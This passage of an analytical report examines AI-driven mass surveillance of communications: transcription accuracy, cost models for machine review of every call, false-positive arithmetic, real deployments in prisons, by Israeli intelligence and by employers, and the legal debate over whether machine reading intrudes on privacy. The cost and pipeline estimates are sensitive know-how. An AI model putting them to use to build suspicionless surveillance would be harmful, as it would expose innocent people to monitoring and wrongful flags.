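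The model can also write a summary, such as "Two men arrange paid transport for eleven people on Thursday." An analyst can read that in a few seconds, but it leaves out the word "cousins", which is the best evidence for the innocent explanation. An analyst who reads only summaries relies on the model to include the details that matter.

### Searching by meaning

Classification requires someone to choose the categories in advance. Semantic search lets an analyst ask a new question later and find passages with a similar meaning, even if they share no words with the question. A language model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the vectors in an index. When the analyst types a question, the software converts that into a vector too, and looks for the stored vectors that point in the most similar direction. A common measure is the cosine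 of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *d*:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction counts. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show how it works.

Suppose the question "Who is behind on a loan?" has the vector (0.9, 0.1). One archived passage, "the bank rang about Papa's house again", has the vector (0.8, 0.2). Another, "I'll loan you my tent", has (0.2, 0.9). The first passage's cosine similarity to the question is 0.99, and the second's is 0.32. A keyword search for "loan" would have returned only the second passage.

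Search engines often run both kinds of search and merge the results, because keywords are still better for finding an exact name or number. The Texas note infers from heavily redacted documents that tools recently approved for the NSA and CIA probably work similarly.

### Searching the past, and searching without a suspect

RHINEHART already let analysts run new queries over months of old traffic, for example when they found a clue and wanted to look for others they had missed. Villasenor calls this kind of archive a surveillance "time machine". With such an archive, if the police arrest a demonstrator they have never heard of, they can go back through years of her phone calls.

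Old recordings also become easier to search as software improves. Speech recognition software released in 2026 may be able to transcribe a call that was too noisy to transcribe in 2010.

Semantic search and classification also make it much easier to search without a suspect. Looking up a phone number returns one person's conversations, but an analyst can now also ask who has been talking about a protest and get back a list of people. Schneier describes more elaborate searches, such as identifying someone's confidants by whom they tell secrets to, or mapping an organisation by finding a person who gives similar instructions to several others and then tracing whom those others pass the instructions on to. These searches combine content with metadata, because a model has to recognise an instruction or a secret before an analyst can use call records to trace where it went.

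Keyword systems could do a crude version of this, since a search for "detonator" doesn't name anyone either. But it finds only people who use the word. A search by meaning can also find people who speak indirectly, whether they are hiding something or talking to a relative who knows what they mean.

### How accurate are the transcripts?

Sorting and searching calls depends on the transcript. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) tested a system on body-camera audio containing 484 words. The system got 84 words wrong, missed 46 and added 27, for an error rate of 32%. The test was very small, but it shows how badly noise and overlapping voices can affect a modern recogniser.

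The best systems do much better on cleaner sound. Their error rates were 20–30% in 2005, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, but the top system now gets about 2% on speech read aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, with results updated to March 2026. The lowest average error rate was 5.4% on short English clips and 7.3% on longer recordings such as company earnings calls and interviews.

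Private calls are probably harder to transcribe. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026) compares two standard collections of telephone speech, one of strangers discussing assigned topics and one of friends and relatives. Researchers generally find the calls between friends and relatives harder, because people who know each other interrupt and change the subject more often.

A low average error rate can also hide the loss of important words. *KeyASRBench* (Wei and Zhao, 2026) tested whether seven systems transcribed names, products and technical terms correctly in Chinese and English recordings. Overall error rates ranged from 5% to 13%, but the systems lost 14–34% of the selected phrases. Wei and Zhao had chosen difficult clips for this test, but the systems still lost 11–27% on a small control set not chosen for difficulty. This is a serious problem for keyword search, since analysts often search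 for names. A language model usually can't recover a stranger's name from context, though it may work out a garbled verb that way.

Accuracy also depends on who is speaking. An often-cited 2020 study of five commercial systems, which *TRIDENT* (2025) summarises, found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites a more recent evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

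Mojarad and Tang tested transcription models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers, focusing on two features of African American English: leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". Omitting the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while the shortened ending mostly affected the transcription of that one word. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which covers 129 hours of role-played service calls in fourteen English accents, also found large gaps in accuracy between the accents transcribed best and worst, even for systems with good averages.

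These errors give speakers of such dialects a little more obscurity, but also make transcripts more likely to attribute to them words they never said.

Mixing languages is less of an obstacle to transcription than it used to be, at least for widely spoken languages. In *CoSE-E* (2026), two leading systems had error rates of roughly 2–9% on speech that mixed English with Spanish, French, German or Chinese. Transcription is much less accurate for some rarer languages. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested Dagbani, Ewe and Twi, which are spoken in Ghana, using 50 samples per dataset. Recognisers built for each language had error rates of 56–64% on young people's speech about health. General-purpose models had error rates above 90%, and some exceeded 100% because they added so many words.

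More training can make speech recognition more accurate. *TRIDENT* reports that Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, had an 89% error rate on Jamaican Patois. Researchers reduced this to 30% by training a smaller version on Patois recordings. By their formula, doubling the training speech cuts the error rate by about 17%. Intelligence agencies have an advantage because they hold large collections of real calls. According to a 2009 memo from GCHQ, the NSA's British partner, the NSA had invested heavily in transcribed intercepts for training its systems. But someone who knows the language generally has to transcribe or correct the recordings before a system can train on them.

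### What would it cost to review every call?

In 2015 the lawyer Jennifer Granick asked whether the government could temporarily store all American phone calls, transcribe them and search the text. Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* quotes her as saying that "the economics of surveillance have totally changed". Anyone can now estimate the cost from public price lists.

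For *H* hours of speech, the basic cost is:

*H* × (transcription price per hour + tokens per hour × price per token)

Tokens are the words and pieces of words by which companies charge for language models. The estimate uses these assumptions:

- Transcription costs $0.20 an hour. Foster (2026), in *Speech-to-text API pricing guide (2026)*, written for the transcription company AssemblyAI, found that most list prices for recorded speech were between $0.12 and $0.38 an hour on 17 November.
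- An hour of continuous talk contains about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. Real calls have pauses, so this is on the high side.
- A small language model reads the transcript once, and writes a label and summary of 300 tokens. OpenAI listed its cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written in October 2026.
- Both speakers are on one audio channel. Some companies charge twice for two channels.
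- A human listener costs $50 an hour, the 2014 estimate for an FBI agent, and hears each call once.

Reading an hour of speech therefore costs $0.0012 (12,000 tokens at $0.10 per million), and writing the label and summary adds $0.00015. With transcription, which accounts for nearly all of the cost, the total is just over $0.20 an hour, about a 250th of the listener's wage. Even GPT-6 Astra, which costs a hundred times as much per token as Luna, would add about $0.14 an hour.

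Some providers are much cheaper. Cloudflare's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* page lists transcription at $0.000513 a minute, or about three cents an hour.

This report has no equally reliable figure for how much Americans talk on the phone, so the table applies Kahle's and Villasenor's assumptions to 340 million people. Together the assumptions give a plausible range, though neither is a measurement. The table counts each call once. Its first row is the earlier example of an archive of ten million nine-minute calls.

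| | Hours of speech | Software at $0.20 an hour | Software with Cloudflare transcription | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million archived calls | 1.5 million | $302,000 | $48,000 | $75 million |
| All US calls for a year, at 300 minutes a month each | 10.2 billion | $2.1 billion | $330 million | $510 billion |
| All US calls for a year, at an hour a day each | 62 billion | $12.5 billion | $2 billion | $3.1 trillion |

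At the $0.20 rate, reviewing the whole archive costs a little more than three average American criminal wiretaps. The agency can then reuse the transcripts. Having the small model reread all ten million to answer a new question costs about $2,000, roughly the daily cost of one wiretap.

A government could avoid list prices by running the software on its own machines. In the *Open ASR Leaderboard* tests, NVIDIA's freely available recogniser Parakeet v3 transcribed long recordings at 1,000 times playback speed on a single A100, a chip introduced in 2020. At that speed, about 1,200 chips could transcribe 10.2 billion hours in a year. If each chip cost $2 an hour to run, which is an assumption, the bill would be about $20 million. Having the small language model read the transcripts would add $14 million at list prices. The total is close to Kahle's 2013 estimate for storing the calls alone,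 but it leaves out engineers, networks and the cost of fixing problems in a large computing project. Parakeet v3 covers only 25 languages and had an error rate of 10.7% on the long recordings.

Email is even cheaper to review because it is already text. Suppose an average message contains 500 tokens and the model writes a 20-token label. Reviewing a million emails would cost $60 by machine and about $417,000 by hand, if a person took 30 seconds over each. For about $5, the model could review as many emails as the Stasi's inspectors opened letters in a day. If every American sent ten emails a day, which is again only an assumption, a year's worth would cost $74 million to review by machine and more than $500 billion by hand.

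These estimates show only what a government could afford to do. Robert Litt, then the US intelligence community's chief lawyer, complained that press coverage of the NSA's speech recognition ignored the difference between what the agency could do and what the law allowed. But The Intercept (2015) reported that Litt also refused to acknowledge that the techniques existed, which made it hard for outsiders to check what the legal limits were. Senator Ron Wyden sided with those who want the law to provide the protection that high costs once did.

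### What is still expensive

An agency has to obtain calls before software can review them. Responding to Kahle's estimate, one reader objected that storage would be the smallest part of the cost, because recording every call would require equipment at exchanges and mobile sites across the country, extra lines to carry the recordings, and agreements with many phone companies. Another reader replied that tapping a few dozen major exchanges and trunk lines would be enough. The difficulty depends on how a country's network is built and whether its law can force companies to help. Access is much easier for a company that already carries the messages or an agency that already has an archive.

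If a conversation is encrypted so that only the two callers' devices can decrypt it, an agency that taps the line has nothing to transcribe. Villasenor warned that governments would keep encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and that they could steal keys, infect phones with spyware or pressure one of the people involved. But breaking into phones usually takes effort for each target, so the agency has to choose whom to monitor, much as it did when it had too few people to listen to calls.

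Poor recordings and rarer languages still require skilled people to check transcripts and train better systems, so monitoring costs more for some groups than for others. A government that wants to monitor a small linguistic minority may find commercial software almost useless, then decide the group is important enough to pay for a special system.

Acting on the results is also expensive. Suppose software reviews all 10.2 billion hours of American calls and flags one hour in a thousand. Analysts would have to listen to 10.2 million hours, which would take about 3,900 people working full time and cost $510 million a year at $50 an hour. That is many times the estimated cost of running the software on the government's own machines, and it excludes the cost of any investigations. The agency could spend less by flagging fewer calls, or by letting officials act on a flag without listening to the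 call.

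## Where automated monitoring is in use, and how often it is wrong

American prisons and jails are more open than most institutions about using software to review phone calls. They tell prisoners that staff monitor calls, which courts broadly allow for safety and law enforcement. Reporters can also use public-records requests to learn what a jail's software flagged, but such requests rarely work with spy agencies and never with private employers.

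### Prison and jail calls

LEO Technologies, a Californian company, began marketing a system called Verus in 2017. According to The Marshall Project (2025), Verus used Amazon's transcription service and flagged keywords that might interest staff. In a 2020 fact sheet, LEO Technologies argued that without Verus, getting information from millions of recorded minutes took "hours that no agency or facility can spare".

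The fullest public record comes from Suffolk County, New York, whose sheriff asked the federal government for $700,000 for such a system, calling it a key tool against gangs and violent crime. According to county documents cited by Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski in *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*, the jail scanned up to 600,000 minutes of calls a month. From April 2019 to May 2020 it monitored more than 2.5 million calls and produced 96 "actionable intelligence reports", about one for every 26,000 calls. Kevin Catalina, the undersheriff who helped run the programme, said it had prevented suicides, uncovered human trafficking and solved violent crimes. But he did not specify how many prisoners had been disciplined or charged as a result, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

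Those figures leave out how many calls the software flagged to produce the 96 reports, so they don't show how often a flag was wrong. The keywords suggest that false alarms were common. For example, deputies sometimes searched for "mara", which can mean a gang or a group of friends. In spring 2020 LEO flagged thousands of calls across its clients' facilities for words such as "cough" and "infection", to help contain outbreaks of COVID-19.

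Some of the most troubling uses involved no software error, and more accurate software would have made them more effective. In Calhoun County, Alabama, the jail used Verus to find calls in which prisoners said it was clean, which the sheriff hoped to use against lawsuits. A LEO executive then cited this in a sales pitch to another jail. In Suffolk County, the system flagged a prisoner who told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID-19 outbreak and talked about contacting the media. Nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO employees received a report on the call. Stephanie Krent, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said that protecting the reputations of the people who run a jail is not a legitimate goal.

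A coalition that includes the privacy group EPIC has also complained that New York prisons and jails illegally recorded and transcribed calls between prisoners and their lawyers. If so, the failure happened before the system classified anything, because it should never have received those calls.

Verus has since spread widely. In May 2026, LEO's five-year contract with the Federal Bureau of Prisons, worth more than $106 million, became public. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* reports that the bureau had asked for software to transcribe, translate and score communications across its 120 institutions, and to map who is in contact with whom. The bureau wanted to find smuggling, gang activity, terrorism and fraud. The company says that more than 250 facilities use Verus and that the system has processed 4.2 billion minutes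 of communications. Paying people $50 an hour to listen to those 70 million hours would have cost $3.5 billion.

The software also does more than it used to. In its 2020 fact sheet, LEO stressed that Verus was neither voice recognition software nor a biometric tool. In July 2026 the company launched Verus Voice AI, which uses voice biometrics to check who is speaking on each call. Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that prisoners can share, swap or force others to hand over the personal codes they use to place calls, but can't exchange voices. LEO says that qualified staff must evaluate each finding before anyone acts on it. But it also advertises on its website that Verus automates parts of the investigator's report, so the person making the decision may be relying on the software's account of the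 call.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is considering a similar system, which is still only a proposal. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees (SCOOP)*, describes an October request to vendors for software that would build voice profiles from archived detainee calls, including the voices of people outside detention who answered. When asked how long it would keep the profiles, ICE said it had not yet specified a period.

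Securus, one of the two largest American prison phone companies, has trained its own model on years of prisoners' calls and messages. 10News reports that the tool had been in early use for a year. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, says it can detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", which would let staff step in sooner. Human agents decide whether to act on what it flags. Prison Phone Justice objects that prisoners know they are being recorded but probably don't know that their conversations could train a model. Errors in such a system are unusually hard to count, because if staff intervene after a flag and no crime follows, the flag may have been wrong or the intervention may have prevented the crime.

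### The Israeli military's archive of Palestinian calls

Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, used to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it defined as suspects. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported in 2025 that the unit had begun storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Several of these sources described a goal of storing "a million calls an hour".

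The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough to store about 200 million hours of recordings. They don't show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. If all of it were recorded speech, about 77,000 people would need a year to listen to it once, with each working the 2,600 hours a year that Bankston and Soltani assume for an FBI agent.

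The officers' case for the archive began with a wave of stabbings and car-rammings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, and some may not have decided to attack until that day. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, wrote that traditional intelligence agencies were helpless against such attacks. An officer who served under Sariel described the solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives. Three said the army had also used it to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. One said that soldiers in the West Bank searched the archive for an excuse when they lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone. These accounts are anonymous and include no count of attacks prevented or people wrongly arrested.

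The unit already uses software to sort what it collects. One system, "noisy message", gives a danger rating to every Palestinian text message the unit collects. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, small language models also transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and pick out people who express anger at the occupation or use words that suggest "troublemaking". This lets commanders who know no Arabic read intercepted conversations and choose people to arrest. One source said a division commander sometimes simply "wants 100 arrests per month".

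Unit 8200 has also been building a large language model that could answer questions about individuals. Three security sources confirmed that it exists, and an intelligence officer who said he led the project described it in a public lecture. One source said the unit had trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Existing models could handle formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, so calls with no intelligence value became useful for training. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether the army had deployed it. An executive whose company's employees worked on the project as reservists warned that such models often give answers that make no sense.

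The Israeli army did not answer specific questions about the model but said it uses a rigorous process to ensure maximum accuracy. Israeli intelligence sources thought accuracy mattered less in the West Bank than the number of arrests the tools made possible. Israel can hold Palestinians there without charge for six months at a time, and sources said a vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone. Because an arrest requires so little evidence, the army has little reason to find out which flags were wrong.

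Microsoft's first review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes that result partly to reviewers getting the least information from the people who knew the most. After the reporting on the archive, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

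Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the stored files, because Microsoft's privacy rules forbid that in this kind of investigation. The review confirms that the ministry used the storage, but the claim that the storage held civilians' calls still depends on the reporters' sources. After publication, the army said that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's business records.

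The practical effect was probably small. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor, and says Microsoft still supplies the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. According to Fortune, the Associated Press had earlier found that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence gathered through mass surveillance.

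### Employers

Regulators require banks to monitor their staff. British banks must record certain calls, which leaves them with more audio than anyone can search by hand. The company Intelligent Voice built software to search it, and a prison later used the same software on its own recordings. New Scientist's *Prisoners’ code word caught by software that eavesdrops on calls* reports that the software revealed prisoners' requests for a "three-way".

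Investigators then worked out that this was code. Prisoners could call only a few approved numbers, so they asked friends or parents to add a third person to the call. According to New Scientist, nobody running the prison's phone surveillance had noticed the code before. The example counts in the software's favour, since staff can't search for a code word they have never heard of.

Other employers monitor written messages. In 2024 CNBC reported that Walmart, Starbucks and other large American companies were using software from the firm Aware on staff chats. Aware said it held about 20 billion interactions from more than three million employees. It said employers could use the software to gauge the mood of their workforce and catch harassment or leaks early. The tool that measures mood does not name individuals, but a separate tool can name them when it detects threats or other behaviour that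 the employer has chosen in advance. Outsiders know little about how often these flags are wrong, because employers seldom publish the results.

### What intelligence agencies are known to do

British and American intelligence agencies have disclosed that they use AI, but have said little about which communications they use it on. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, compiles evidence from leaks, procurement notices and official statements. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their agencies used AI to summarise and to find key information in "a sea of data". The British government has put another £330 million into a national security investment fund. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon had a contract to host data for British intelligence agencies.

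Privacy International infers from this evidence that agencies can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. That is plausible, but a summarising tool may be used on newspapers rather than phone calls. The CIA's ChatGPT-like tool, for example, analyses open-source information. The leaked documents describe the NSA's older speech-search systems in much more detail than any public source describes Western agencies' use of language models on intercepted calls.

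The agencies' best argument is that software may notice threats that people miss. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told +972 Magazine that this was possible but that such tools also risk drawing false connections.

Like Schneier, Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that AI removes the old limit on mass surveillance. After Edward Snowden's leaks, Ball writes, the NSA could show Congress only that its programme had helped catch someone who donated $8,500 to the Somali terror group al-Shabab. Ball attributes this to the agency collecting more than it could analyse. There may instead have been very little to find, in which case faster analysis would mostly produce more false alarms.

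### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

The base rate is the share of communications that are relevant to an agency. Suppose a system scans a billion messages a day, of which one in a million, or 1,000, are relevant. If it catches 99% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, it will find 990 relevant messages and flag about a million innocent ones. These false positives outnumber the true hits by about a thousand to one.

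In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of relevant messages that the software catches and *f* the share of innocent messages that it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With the numbers above, the result is about 0.1%. If one message in a thousand were relevant, about half the messages the same software flagged would be relevant. A jail looking for prisoners who share codes may therefore get useful results from software that would be useless for finding terrorists among the general public.

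At five minutes a case, people would need some 83,000 hours a day to check every flag, or more than 10,000 staff working eight-hour shifts. An agency can reduce the work by running a second automated check on the flagged messages. If that check keeps 95% of the true hits and 1% of the false ones, about 940 true hits and 10,000 false ones remain. Reviewing them takes about 900 hours a day, or 114 staff. About one in twelve of the remaining flags is correct, which many detectives would consider a good lead. The system still misses 60 relevant messages a day, and staff still read the messages of some 10,000 innocent people.

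This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so that the second is no more likely to flag an innocent message that the first flagged than any other innocent message. That is often unrealistic, because the innocent messages the first check flags are the ones that look most suspicious, such as a joke about a bomb or a novelist's research. If a speech recogniser mistranscribes a word, both checks also work from the same error.

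In the worst case, the second check removes no false positives. If a check that wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages ran on all billion, it would flag ten million, which could include all of the first check's million false positives. The table shows how the workload changes with the overlap between the two checks' false positives, keeping the number of true hits at 940 for simplicity.

| False positives that survive the second check | Number left per day | Share of flags that are right | Human checking per day |
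|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10,000 | 8.6% | 900 hours |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.9% | 8,400 hours |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.2% | 42,000 hours |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 83,000 hours |

An agency therefore has to test the second check on messages that the first has flagged. It can also make the two checks less likely to make the same errors by giving the second one different evidence, such as the original audio instead of the transcript.

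Human review may not catch errors if reviewers defer to the software. +972 Magazine's sources said this happened with Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to list tens of thousands of suspected militants for bombing. They said human approval was a "rubber stamp", even though the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

### Scanning private messages in Europe

The best real-world figures on mistaken reports come from the search for child sexual abuse material. American technology companies send what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, which passes reports to police in the relevant country. In 2024, when a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 such reports. It found that 99,375, or 48%, did not involve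 a crime under German law.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained Irish police data on 4,192 reports of suspected child abuse material from 2020. Police confirmed 852 of them (20%) and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The rest fell into neither group.

These percentages are far better than the one in a thousand in the single-check example, but they don't measure the same thing. They leave out flags that company staff rejected before reporting, and they include material from public posts and online storage as well as private messages. A report can also be accurate without describing a crime, because American and German law define the offences differently. The figures don't include the number of messages scanned, so they can't be used to calculate what share of innocent messages the software flags.

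Much of this scanning looks for known images. Software reduces each picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures that people have already confirmed as abuse. The developers of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching program, estimate that it wrongly matches at most one image in 50 billion. At that rate, scanning a billion pictures a day would produce one false match about every 50 days. The list can still include the fingerprint of a picture that someone wrongly classified as abuse, and a match doesn't show why a person sent the picture.

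Software that looks for adults grooming children has to use the words and context of a new conversation to classify it as criminal or not, because there is no confirmed original to compare it with. A teenager flirting with a classmate may write much the same things as an adult posing as a teenager. The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for its proposed scanning law cites Microsoft's figure that 88% of the conversations its grooming detector flagged were still suspect after human review. That figure depends on how common grooming was on the services where Microsoft used the tool. If grooming were a tenth as common on another service, only 42% of the conversations flagged there would be suspect, even with the same error rates.

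## Whether reading by a machine is an intrusion

If a scanner wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand, no person reads the other 999. Some judges and scholars hold that the writers of the 999 have lost no privacy. Others hold that a machine's reading is as bad as an officer's, or worse. The answer already has practical consequences. Since 2023, a court has let the NSA's software label and organise stored communications without meeting the conditions that apply when an analyst searches them.

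### The argument from exposure

The case for thinking that machine reading doesn't intrude has two premises:

1. People lose privacy only when somebody learns something about them.
2. Software doesn't learn anything in the relevant sense.

If both are true, scanning that shows nobody anything takes no privacy away.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended automated filtering in the Washington Post in December 2005, days after newspapers revealed that the NSA was wiretapping without warrants. He argued that only a sentient being can violate privacy, and that filtering protects people by keeping officers from looking at irrelevant messages. A program can discard two sisters' conversation about their father's debts before anybody hears it, while a human sorter would have to listen to learn that it was irrelevant. *When Robot Eyes Are Watching You*, by Bankston and Stepanovich,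 summarises Posner's argument clearly but rejects it.

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson gave the first premise a fuller defence in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011). *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the Texas Law Review note on Section 702, quotes his view that privacy violations all involve exposure to another person, "an observer capable of judging us and imposing social sanctions". People aren't embarrassed when a spam filter reads their love letters. Tokson also found that internet users distinguish sharply between disclosing something to a person and to an automated system. That evidence is older than chatbots, and people may feel differently about software that can discuss their letters with them.

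Tokson's conclusion would give email more legal protection. If only people count as an audience, a sender doesn't disclose an email by sending it through a company's computers, which could otherwise count as disclosure under the third-party doctrine. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, a Harvard Law Review note, points out that this reasoning conflicts with *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which extended the doctrine to information that companies collect automatically, such as the numbers a caller dials. A government that relies on both *Smith* and Posner is counting the phone company's machine as an audience but not its own.

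Boyden (2012), in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, applies the exposure argument to the federal statute that forbids intercepting communications. Boyden argues that a communication is intercepted only if a person could become aware of its contents, so a program that scans an email and keeps no record of its contents doesn't intercept it. Such scanning may still harm people, but Boyden doesn't count that harm as a loss of privacy and leaves it to other laws.

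Boyden's argument exempts much less than Posner's. If an agency transcribes calls and stores the transcripts, an analyst could read them tomorrow, so there is plainly the potential for human awareness of what was said.

### How big is a scan?

Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, asks how much of a database the government searches when it runs a filter over all of it. Suppose an analyst scans ten million archived calls and gets twelve hits. The analyst may have searched ten million calls, twelve calls or some number in between, and courts disagree about how to measure such scans. The answer matters because the Fourth Amendment provides no oversight if the scan isn't a search, ordinarily requires a warrant if the search is small, and forbids a limitless search even with a warrant.

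Kerr would measure the search mainly by the filter's settings, and ask what information the results expose to human observation, either expressly or by implication. If the analyst asks for every call from one number in Lyon on 3 March, the results reveal very little about anyone else. But if the analyst asks which of a small firm's employees have talked about joining a union, and three names come back, the analyst also learns something about every employee who isn't on the list. Even an empty list would be informative. Kerr's test therefore protects people better than counting the hits would, though it doesn't protect callers about whom the results reveal nothing.

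The Supreme Court did not settle the matter in *Chatrie*, the geofence case. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant rested on probable cause and was specific enough. Both questions involve how to measure a scan of millions of people's data.

### The argument from power

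Bankston and Stepanovich reviewed American statutes and case law on automated scanning. They conclude that a machine reading your email is as bad for privacy as a person reading it, and may be worse. Many privacy advocates argue that machines read faster, on a far larger scale, and with perfect memory. Google and the NSA both respond that they strictly limit which emails their staff can look at, and Bankston and Stepanovich ask whether those limits are enough.

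A machine's speed and memory matter mainly because they increase what a person could find out later, so this complaint is largely about the capacity to search. Two philosophical traditions help explain why a capacity might be objectionable before anyone uses it.

Charles Fried argued in 1968 that privacy is our control over information about ourselves, not just other people's lack of it. On this account, the sisters lose privacy when the agency records their call, because from then on someone else decides who hears it. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers (the name refers to the Roman republic, not the American party) make a similar point about freedom. They argue that a slave whose kind master never has him beaten is still unfree, because the master could order a beating at any time. An official who can listen to anybody's calls at will has a milder power of the same kind.

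Judith Jarvis Thomson raised an objection to the control account in 1975. In her example, your neighbour invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. You no longer control whether he sees you at home, but Thomson held that he doesn't violate your right to privacy until he aims the device at your house. The objection works well against the claim that merely owning surveillance software is an intrusion, but less well against an archive, because the agency has already collected and stored the sisters' communications. Republican theorists would then ask whether anyone can look at those communications without having to answer to somebody else.

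### Testing the arguments on four machines

Suppose a sealed machine transcribes and interprets every call, reports nothing and erases everything. Under the exposure argument there is no loss, because nobody learns anything. Republican theorists have little to complain about either, provided that nobody can unseal the machine. Only under the control account is the machine itself objectionable, but then it is hard to explain why a spam filter that nobody asked for is harmless. Most of the disagreement is about whether such a machine could exist for long, since whoever controls a scanner's settings can later make it report something.

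The second machine reports only people who have very probably committed a crime. Bambauer, in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, calls such systems "filtered dragnets". They give police a person's data only if it matches details highly distinctive of a crime, and they remove everything irrelevant to that crime. DNA matching can work like this, and so can software that looks for child abuse images. Bambauer argues that filtered dragnets may even reduce intrusion overall, by clearing innocent people whom detectives would otherwise have investigated.

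The legal model for this is the drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court has held that under certain conditions a dog's sniff isn't a search, and the Harvard note extracts four of them from the cases. A program that looks for crime in phone calls does badly on three:

- The dog must pick up the scent without intruding into a constitutionally protected area. The content of a call has had constitutional protection since *Katz*. The note itself, which favours well-designed searches of other data, accepts that feeding intimate conversations from the marital bedroom into such a program would offend the Constitution.
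- The dog must react only to illegal activity. A call about eleven cousins at the same price each may describe people smuggling or a wedding.
- No person may see anything private until the dog's bark has established probable cause. Designers can build this into software.
- The dog must rarely be wrong. A scanner that looks for rare crimes among millions of innocent calls produces mostly false alarms.

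The best legal argument for scanning without suspicion compares the software to a drug-sniffing dog. That comparison fits software that matches known images much better than software that interprets conversations, so the argument covers hardly any of the monitoring that language models add.

Even a perfect filter might be dangerous. In a 1984 dissent, Justice Brennan imagined a device that instantly detects whether someone is carrying cocaine, which police could use on every house in a neighbourhood. Bambauer agrees that this should worry people but thinks privacy is the wrong reason. She argues that American law criminalises too much, punishes too harshly, and lets police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue. People can live with that because most offences go undetected. If detection became nearly perfect, almost anyone could go to prison whenever an official chose. Bambauer would allow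 filtered dragnets only if police use them evenhandedly, and would allow arrest only for conduct abhorrent enough to deserve prison. She concedes that this programme is "almost embarrassingly" ambitious, since courts would have to judge the criminal law itself.

Her argument is especially relevant to conversations. Some countries make it a crime to insult the head of state. A perfect filter for that offence would flag only offenders and reveal nothing about them beyond the offence. The exposure argument therefore gives little reason to object to the filter, even though it would be one of the most oppressive machines a government could build.

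The third machine, acting by itself, reads the Ohio sister's calls, gives her a high risk score and puts her on a no-fly list. No person has learned anything she said. Boyden can reply that the sister has suffered a harm, but not a privacy harm, and should seek a remedy under another law. But if the reading wasn't an intrusion, privacy law doesn't restrict it, and the sister has to challenge the listing without knowing which conversation caused it.

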